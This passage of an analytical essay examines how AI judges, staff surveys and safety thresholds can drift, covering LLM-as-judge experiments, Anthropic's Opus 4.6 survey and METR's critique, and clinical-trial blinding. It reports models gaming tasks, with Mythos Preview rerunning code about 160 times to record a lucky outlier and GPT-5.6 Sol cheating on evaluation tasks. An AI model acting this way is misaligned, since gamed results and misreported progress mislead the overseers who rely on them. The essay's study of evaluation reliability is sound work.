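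Clearer instructions reduced the wrong labels in Lynch's experiment. When the prompt stated that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the standard version fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But it gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to choose. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

Lynch and colleagues also kept the original wording and let judges formally decline to label a transcript. The Claude judges mostly declined, but in the standard version Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 26.7% of the time. With the consequence reversed, no Claude judge gave the wrong label more than 3.3% of the time. A developer who offers judges this option should therefore track which transcripts they decline to label. If judges decline mainly when the honest verdict would be a fail, the remaining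 verdicts will make the graded model look better than it is, even if they are all correct.

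## AI judges given an acceptance mark or a different standard

The judges in Gupta's experiment knew what low scores could lead to, but not what the pass mark was. Ante Kapetanovic and colleagues came closer to giving AI judges a pass mark in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight judges score texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the mark for acceptance, and sometimes showed them an earlier score below that. Most of the judges became stricter, whereas New York teachers who re-marked a failing paper tended to raise its score.

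### An earlier score below the mark

The 20 texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Every judge scored every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The earlier score was therefore unrelated to the text's quality, but the judges could not know this.

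The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share scoring at least 4.0 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

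The changes in acceptance for the last two Llama models are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The figure for Claude is also imprecise (the 95% interval for its average score is −1.14 to −0.25) because there were only 20 texts and the effect varied between them.

The fall in a judge's average score is a poor guide to the fall in its acceptance rate. Gemma's scores dropped less than a third as much as those of Llama 3.2 3B, but its acceptance rate dropped nearly twice as much. A small change in severity affects acceptance only for texts that score near the 4.0 mark, so it can change the acceptance rate a lot if many texts score near it.

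Unlike a teacher grading a student's paper, the judges had no obvious reason to want a text to pass. They may simply have treated the earlier score as evidence of quality, as a person might. If so, a higher earlier score should have lowered the new score less. This was true of one summary, for which GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 with each extra point on the earlier score. But for one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which looks more like a penalty for having failed before. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed the judges an earlier score above 4.0, so it is unclear whether a previous pass would have made them more lenient.

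The effect matters for systems that rescore rejected work after revision. If the judge sees the old failing score, a revision may have to be better than a first draft to pass. Based on GPT-4.1's average shift, a revision that would otherwise score about 4.4 would receive 4.0.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores did not remove the shift. On the one summary used for this test, the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 without the warning and 0.46 with it. The warning raised scores whether or not an earlier score was given, so the average with an earlier score rose from 3.82 to 4.04. A developer who looked only at whether the text passed might think the warning had worked. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the shift to 0.63.

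The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages instead of scoring texts. A wrong earlier label reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to 68%, but caused no measurable loss when the warning was included. Leaving the old score or label out of the prompt avoids the problem.

### The missing pass-mark experiment

Kapetanovic and colleagues describe the 4.0 pass mark as part of the scoring guidance, and each judge had to return an accept-or-reject verdict as well as a score. The judges therefore probably knew the mark, although the paper does not quote the guidance in full. The experiment measures the effect of an earlier failing score and the notes that came with it. It cannot show how knowing the mark affected scores, because the guidance was the same in all three conditions.

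Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only whether an AI judge knows a numerical pass mark. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) has the nearest design. In it, AI judges scored other models' answers about short clips. The original prompt included the average human score for each clip, and the researchers compared it with a prompt that left the average out. They were concerned that the average would raise the judges' scores. But a human average is not a pass mark, because falling below it need not have any consequence for a model.

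A direct and inexpensive test would be to have AI judges score the same texts under three prompts, identical except that one gives a pass mark of 3.7, one gives 4.2, and one gives none. If scores bunched just above 3.7 under the first prompt and just above 4.2 under the second, the stated mark would be the only plausible cause. These marks would be better than 4.0 because judges may favour round numbers anyway. The prompts should leave out what happens to a text that fails, so that the judges know as little as possible about the stakes.

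The test would also need a prompt that uses 3.7 for something irrelevant, such as the form's version number. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend a similar control for their own experiment because the number itself might affect the judge.

### Judges told to apply a different standard

A shift in verdicts is not always a fault, because an operator who rewrites the standard wants the judge's severity to change. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had each AI judge apply two written safety policies to 200 records of what AI agents had done. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one counted any violation as unsafe, while the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations.

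| Judge | Verdicts that changed | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Of 516 changes, 515 went in the intended direction. The judges clearly followed the policy, but that doesn't mean they changed by the right amount. A judge that called every record safe under the lenient policy would also change only in the intended direction.

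Human labels are a rough guide to how many verdicts should change between the two policies. People labelled the records under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for about a tenth of the full collection. Weng and colleagues deliberately drew half of their main sample from those records. If the 200 records had the same mix, the human labels changed on about 100 of them, compared with 141 for DeepSeek and 64 for Claude Haiku. The human standards were worded differently from the two policies, though, so neither judge was necessarily wrong.

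Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, to find out how much of the judges' behaviour came from something other than following the policy. Three people checked each pair of wordings. Even when the prompt stayed the same, up to 6.8% of repeated verdicts disagreed. Beyond this background rate, the rewordings changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of the four smaller judges' verdicts, and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The largest effect of any one kind of rewording was 10.4%, for Gemini when the sentences were restructured.

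The judges' weakest response to a new standard, 32%, was about three times their strongest response to a rewording, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Still, an operator who reworded a policy without meaning to alter it could change several verdicts in a hundred.

Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes are the usual inconsistency. But their direction suggests that any official-looking note can make a judge stricter, which could also explain Kapetanovic's results. The attempt number might have had some effect even without the earlier score.

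### A strict instruction that stopped models grading

An instruction can also change a grader's severity far more than its author intended. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had already marked each student's work, and their totals out of 35 differed by 2.61 on average.

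The usual prompt told the model to be a strict but fair teaching assistant. The researchers replaced this with three sentences telling it to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for any faulty or incomplete task, and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 marks, which the researchers treat as outside the usable range. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost everyone zero.

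The leading closed models also became harsher but remained usable. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 marks to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

The harsh tone was not the main problem. When the researchers changed "harsh" to "fair" and kept the other two sentences, Mistral still gave nearly everyone zero. Two other stern preambles without those sentences each pushed only 2 of 13 models out of the usable range. Habibullah and colleagues examined three models most closely, and the ban on partial credit alone stopped two of them from grading.

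The ban contradicted the mark scheme, which was in the same prompt and awarded partial credit. Some models seem to have followed one instruction in the score and the other in the explanation. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros came with an explanation that listed marks the student had earned. But this conflict doesn't explain every failure. When the researchers removed the breakdown of marks from the prompt, which should have reduced the conflict, the scores got worse.

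These models' scores moved in the direction requested in the preamble, so the direction of a shift cannot show whether a judge is still working properly. To check that, an operator would need to compare the judge's scores with some human scores.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how severely a model marks without the preamble. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten models less accurate but seven more accurate, because those seven usually marked too generously. A developer who tested only one of the seven on that exam might conclude that the preamble was an improvement.

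Habibullah and colleagues largely fixed the problem by further training five small models on about 3,900 examples that people had marked. Harsh preambles then changed the models' average error by at most 0.32 marks. This is reassuring if the preamble is a mistake, but an operator who wanted a stricter standard would also need to check that such a model still responded to one.

### Challenging only the failing verdicts

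In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, then challenged their choices. Some challenges expressed doubt, some said that experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring the other answer. The judges reversed 49% of their decisions overall, and 74% when the challenge cited experts. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of 200 decisions.

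When challenged, the models were only slightly more likely to reverse wrong choices than right ones. They reversed 54% of the choices that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed.

This would be a serious problem if a developer challenged only the fails. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers, of which 50 deserve to pass, and correctly passes 40 of those and correctly fails 40 of the rest. The table assumes that a challenge reverses pass-or-fail verdicts at the same rates as it reversed these choices.

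| | No challenge | Only fails challenged | Every verdict challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 50 | 73 | 50 |
| Passes that are undeserved | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 67 | 55 |

Challenging only the fails, a form of one-sided re-checking, nearly triples the undeserved passes here. In the Regents example, re-marking narrow passes as well as near misses reduced the mistakes. Checking both sides does not work here, because a challenge pushes the judge towards the opposite verdict instead of getting an independent second mark. Challenging every verdict restores the pass rate to 50 but produces even more wrong verdicts.

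The 49% may be too high for other settings. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose at random which answer each challenge would support, so some challenges agreed with the judge. The judge changed 19.4% of its decisions, and these did not shift overall towards the answer the challenge supported. Judging by their figures, a challenge that opposed the judge's choice reversed it only about 18% of the time. At that rate, challenging only the fails in the example would produce about 59 passes instead of 73.

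Repeated challenges give the developer another way to influence the result, through a sampling shift. When Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 decisions three times in a row, the judge changed its verdict at least once in 27 of them, but only 11 verdicts differed from the original after the third challenge. A developer who stopped at the first reversal would therefore overturn more than twice as many verdicts as one who completed all three challenges.

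### When only the model changes

A judge's severity can also change when its developer updates the model, even if the operator changes nothing. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays and scoring prompt stayed the same, so he could compare older and newer versions of a model directly.

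| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would plausibly produce, but they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet line, so an operator cannot assume that newer versions are always stricter. All the models ran on one hosting service, and differences in how it ran them may have contributed to the changes.

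A school that switched its AI grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see the average score fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. If it also announced a pass mark that year, it could easily blame the announcement for the drop.

Sunkavalli tested a simple way to catch such changes, which is to have both versions score the same fixed essays and compare the results essay by essay. The usual test statistic is

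t = average change ÷ (standard deviation of the changes ÷ √n)

where n is the number of essays. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 50 points. With 20 essays, the average change has a standard error of about 11 points, so a shift of 133 is unmistakable but a shift of 19 could easily be chance. With 100 essays the standard error falls to 5 points, and the smaller shift becomes clear too.

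This is close to what Sunkavalli found when he drew repeated samples from his data. Scoring 20 essays three times with each version was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 took about 100 essays. False alarms occurred in 4% to 6% of comparisons where the version had not changed. The test was exploratory and used scores he had already collected, so it does not show how well the method would work over months of real use.

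Checking agreement with human scores instead would often have shown that something had changed, but not whether the judge had become stricter or by how much.

The operator should score the fixed essays before an update, because the old version may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through his study. The essays should cover the whole range of quality and include some near the pass mark. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, so the average shift may be wrong for essays near the pass mark.

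The fixed essays also have to go through the same prompt as real work, including any earlier scores, notes or pass marks that the judge is normally given. A check that uses a bare prompt can detect a change in the model but will miss a shift like the one Kapetanovic and colleagues found. Scoring the essays both with and without these additions would show whether the model or the additions had moved the scores.

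## Staff judgements at an AI developer and the Claude Opus 4.6 survey

AI developers grade their own models before releasing them, and some of the most important verdicts now come from staff instead of tests. In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior researcher. Five said it already could or probably would be able to within three months. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that none of the 16 held that view.

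The answer mattered because of a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer names in its safety policy, along with the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches that level. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then had to give the model strong protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had, and explain in writing how the model might do harm by pursuing goals its developers did not intend and how Anthropic had reduced that risk.

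Crossing the threshold would therefore have changed little immediately. In the *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write this kind of explanation for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, to avoid making difficult calls about edge cases. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. But later that month Anthropic also used the survey in its *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

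### Why the tests no longer settled it

Anthropic's automated tests could show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it had reached it. A model that fails at short research tasks cannot do a researcher's whole job, but one that succeeds may still be unable to plan a month's work. On one set of tasks, a score below 0.6 meant that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612.

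In another test, the model had to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard tools and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up. It still failed some tests, including writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. But Anthropic concluded in the system card for Opus 4.6 that most of the tests were saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the results to rule anything out.

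That left the decision to people. One team wrote a report on the model's abilities and another criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision with the chief executive. Anthropic says the decision was based mainly on the staff survey.

### Sixteen answers and five follow-ups

The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and software around the model could make it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. The table shows the first answers and how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the position after the follow-up.

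| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, already | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic followed up with the five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it had made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

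It was reasonable to question people who seemed to contradict themselves, but Anthropic contacted all five who said yes. It says only that "several" of them had given surprising answers, so at least one may have been contacted just for saying yes. It reports no similar check on the 11 who said the replacement was unlikely. This one-sided re-checking could only reduce the number of yes answers, just as re-marking near misses in New York's Regents exams could only add passes.

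Some of the 11 might have changed their minds too. Across all 16 respondents, estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. An "unlikely" from someone who reported getting eight times as much done would be as surprising as a yes from someone who got little help. Others may have had too high a threshold in mind, such as replacing an experienced colleague. If nearly a third of the respondents misunderstood the question, some of the 11 probably did too. Anthropic could have sent all 16 a clearer definition and asked them to answer again.

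One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold, though Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic nevertheless wrote in the Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct the wording.

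Changing one answer out of 16 would hardly affect the decision, but it matters for the claim that nobody disagreed, because a unanimous result is more reassuring than one with an unresolved answer. The system card was more open than the Risk Report's summary of the survey, since it included the first answers and explained the follow-up. It also reported that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools.

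### METR's objections

The respondents knew the threshold and at least some of what depended on it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs into the decision. The survey's title named ASL-4, the safety level linked to the threshold. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

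METR thought this wording might encourage staff to understate what the model could do, and that people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It considered both problems minor. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Five people also said yes on a survey worded this way, so at least those five were willing to give the less convenient answer.

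In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was more worried about groupthink and professional and social pressure. Anthropic's staff work for the company whose model they were grading, much as Gujarat's auditors worked for the factories they inspected. But some employees may have joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and might be more willing than outsiders to call a model dangerous. The survey can't show which of these pressures was stronger.

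METR's more serious objection was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all choose that answer, and Anthropic could report that none of them believed the model met the threshold. But a 30% chance is far too high to conclude that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

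METR also doubted that staff could estimate these chances accurately, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about their own work. Staff who had spent little time with the model would find it especially hard to judge what it could do with better tools. The question asked only about "modest" improvements to those tools, but Anthropic left that word out of the Risk Report. Someone who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have answered differently about large ones.

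Even a perfect answer to the question would have left a gap in the argument. AI systems might run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. This would not replace the researchers, but it could make progress much faster, which METR thought could create the same risks.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of anyone automating a dangerous field of research with it. Without that outside evidence, METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The months of public use came after Anthropic's decision, so they support its conclusion without showing that its method was sound.

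Anthropic also had a study of internal use at the time, which found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that would have been straightforward for a junior researcher. This is more direct evidence against full automation than a survey of opinions is, although a few failures would not rule out a large acceleration.

METR's review was not completely independent either, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR hopes to remove this right in future. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way.

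### How the Opus 4.5 survey differed

Anthropic had surveyed 18 staff about Opus 4.5 three months earlier. Most were among the 30 employees who were the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work and kept notes. None thought it had crossed the threshold, though two described it, with significant caveats, as a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

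Anthropic decided before the survey that it would rule out the model having reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was less than 3x.

Opus 4.6 would have met both conditions of the earlier rule based on the first answers. Five of the 16 respondents (31%) answered yes, and the median reported productivity gain was 100%, or twice the output. The questions differ, but yes should have been an easier answer in the 4.6 survey, because its question allowed for three months of improvements. If Anthropic had kept the earlier rule, it could have reported all five yes answers and still ruled the threshold out.

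The developer set no rule for Opus 4.6, saying only that it would expect a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most kinds of work. Readers could therefore disagree about whether five affirmative responses counted as many. The follow-up removed this ambiguity, but it also made the result look clearer than the first answers had been.

Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed, including people from general research and infrastructure in the 4.6 survey because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. The average estimate of productivity gains fell from 220% to 152%, although the model was newer. Neither group was clearly better to survey, since heavy users know more about what the model can do but have less typical jobs. Asking both groups about both models would have shown how much of the fall came from the change of respondents.

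### A higher threshold and a less visible judgement

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, first applied in the February Risk Report, replaced the old threshold. According to the system card for Anthropic's next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold under version 3.1 if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it can dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

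Anthropic says it wants to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Doubling each employee's output would less than double the pace of progress, because research effort has diminishing returns. For example, if the pace rises with the square root of effort, doubling everyone's output increases it by 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

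Anthropic used the old survey question again for Mythos Preview. One of 18 respondents thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it kept the answers as given.

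This improved on the previous survey because readers can see what staff said and decide how much to discount it. But the results should also have raised doubts about the survey. About the same share of respondents leaned towards yes as in the first answers for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview did better on all six research tests that Anthropic reported for both models using the standard tools. Staff may expect more of a "replacement" as models improve, which would be grader drift, or the second group may have been harder to impress. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different answer options, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

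Anthropic called the results "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Mowshowitz objected that the survey could rule out the model being a replacement only if its results were inconsistent with that possibility. Thirteen of 18 people gave the model less than an even chance, which is not enough to rule it out.

The final decision rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, which drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic thought this judgement was well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to others, so it published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as a new best. The examples show that the model could fail in ways a good researcher would not, but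 they don't show how often it did, because they came from a search through reports of problems.

Anthropic had also begun tracking how fast its models improved, since steady progress would suggest that AI was not yet speeding up research. Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, so this check could not rule out acceleration, and the verdict on the threshold again depended on staff judgement. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-driven research and kept its verdict, with moderately less confidence.

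For some later models, Anthropic relied partly on comparison with other models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the research threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This approach is sensible if the verdict on the stronger model was right, but a mistaken verdict would carry over to every model cleared by comparison with it.

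By August, the company's estimate was closer to the new threshold. According to an account of the August Risk Report carried by Webull, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It had become less confident in this judgement because its tests were saturating. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating.

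The Anthropic staff who produce the estimate know that the policy gives doubling as its example of dramatic acceleration. One estimate below that line isn't evidence that anyone lowered it, but a published range, such as 1.4 to 1.9 times, would let outsiders judge how close it was to doubling. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the report, had not done so.

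The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises a similar question about manipulation rather than research. A version of the model with its safeguards removed scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified this result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the use of simulated people would make a low score doubtful too. If Anthropic would have accepted a low score as reassuring, it was applying a stricter standard of evidence to the unwelcome result.

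### Correcting the measure or moving the line?

Anthropic was arguably correcting a poor measure. The old threshold, whether a model could replace one junior researcher, was a stand-in for the danger the company most wanted to know about, that AI progress will run out of control. The new threshold also covers AI that speeds up research without replacing everyone, a possibility METR thought the February report had missed. Anthropic had also decided before Opus 4.6 existed that its safety explanations should not depend on AI R&D-4. It now treats the risk of a model pursuing unintended goals separately, and it published an assessment of that risk for Mythos Preview even though the model had not crossed the research threshold.

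But the timing also fits a developer changing a threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic had just written that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that models in the near future could well cross the old threshold. The new one requires replacing a whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The second condition resembles the old policy's higher threshold, AI R&D-5, which called for much stronger security. Unlike the exam boards that raised the boundary for GCSE English in 2012, Anthropic builds the model being judged, as well as setting the threshold and choosing who judges whether the model has reached it.

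Both descriptions may be true. Anthropic had good reasons to separate its safety explanations from the old threshold, and the safeguards that AI R&D-4 required remained in place. The change's weakness is that outsiders can check much less of the new judgement. They could at least argue about a score of 0.612 against a limit of 0.6, but they can't see the conversations behind an executive's overall impression.

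A developer can make such a change easier to trust by applying both the old and new thresholds to several models. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer has to explain why the difference is acceptable. Anthropic partly did this by repeating the junior-researcher question for Mythos Preview.

### Treating doubt as a yes

OpenAI has resolved similar doubts the other way. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. In February 2026, the same month as the Opus 4.6 survey, it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. It applied both classifications as a precaution, without claiming definite evidence that either model had reached the threshold, and released both models with additional safeguards.

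This is a lower criterion for the verdict "High", since OpenAI only had to be unable to rule it out. Under the same rule, five yes answers out of 16 would probably have been enough to treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed AI R&D-4, and there would have been less reason to question the five. Staff may also find it easier to admit doubt if they don't have to claim that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic also took precautions of this kind when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for them. It compared its handling of Opus 4.6 with that decision, but for Opus 4.6 it took some of the precautions while still judging the model to be below the threshold.

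Being cautious is easier when the safeguards are ready and the product can still be released, so OpenAI's two decisions don't show what a developer would do if the higher classification delayed a model for months. A developer that treats every doubtful model as above the threshold also learns less about which models actually cross it, and staff may stop taking the label seriously.

### Publishing the result under every scoring rule

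METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, an evaluation listed in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol sometimes cheated, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure gives the lowest figure, and counting it as a success gives the highest. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible. If a safety policy set its threshold at 40 hours, the choice of counting rule alone would determine whether Sol had crossed it.

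METR published all three figures and did not consider them robust. Publishing them cannot show which rule is right, and a developer with a 40-hour limit would still have to pick one, but its readers would know what results the other rules gave. Anthropic could have summarised its survey in the same way in the Risk Report, by stating that five of 16 respondents leaned towards yes at first and that none of the 15 who gave a direct answer leaned that way after the follow-up.

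## Whether to hide the threshold from graders

Publishing a result under every scoring rule helps readers, but the graders still know the threshold. An organisation could instead hide it from them, as England's government did with the phonics check. Some clinical trials offer some evidence on whether hiding information from assessors works, because two assessors judged the same patients and only one knew who had received the new treatment.

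### Two assessors for the same patients

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable results, covering 4,391 patients. Most tested surgery or another procedure, and the assessors gave yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a wound had healed. A "blinded" assessor doesn't know which treatment the patient received. In a trial of laser treatment for angina, an assistant interviewed the patients for the blinded verdict, and a cardiologist then graded their chest pain.

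For each trial, Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds of failure without it. A figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then compared the two assessors:

ratio = odds ratio from unblinded assessor ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessor

The average ratio was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so assessors who knew the treatment made the odds ratio look 36% better on average. Two later reviews by the same group also found exaggeration. For outcomes measured on a scale, the exaggeration was 0.23 standard deviations, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. For outcomes measured as the time until an event, the equivalent ratio was 0.73.

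In the 2012 review, reclassifying a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the bias. Suppose a trial has 100 patients, and the blinded assessor finds that 10 of 50 treated wounds and 15 of 50 untreated ones have failed to heal. The odds ratio is 0.58. If the unblinded assessor counts three of the ten treated failures as healed, the odds ratio falls to 0.38, about 0.65 times the blinded assessor's figure, although the two assessors agree on 97 of the 100 patients. Real assessors agreed less often, on a median of 78% of patients, but many of their disagreements must have cancelled out.

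The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards everyone. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients who got the new treatment, and 18% fewer among the rest. Some of this leniency may have arisen because an unblinded doctor might examine a wound in person, while the blinded assessor had only a photograph. But that would not easily explain why the gap was larger for patients who got the new treatment.

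The size of the bias varied greatly, and in six of the trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 36% to correct the results of trials without blinding.

### Why comparing whole trials gave a different answer

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials that did not, and found almost no average difference in the estimated effects. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, made this comparison within 46 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of the same medical question. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also compared different trials, and found no average difference in side effects.

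| What the researchers compared | Trials | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessors of the same patients (Hróbjartsson and colleagues) | 21 | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes (Moustgaard and colleagues) | 397 | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Different trials, side effects of medicines (*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*) | 858 | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

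Chance may explain part of the gap between the first two rows, because both intervals include a ratio of 0.9. But by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in 25.

Comparing two assessors within one trial keeps the patients and their treatment the same, so little besides the assessors and their methods can explain a difference in verdicts. Two separate trials differ in many ways. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, because patients follow the treatment less strictly. In those trials, lenient assessors could raise a small benefit to about the level that the blinded trials found, and the comparison would show no bias. The researchers may also have misclassified some trials, since publications often don't make clear who was blinded, and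 random misclassification pulls the ratio towards 1.

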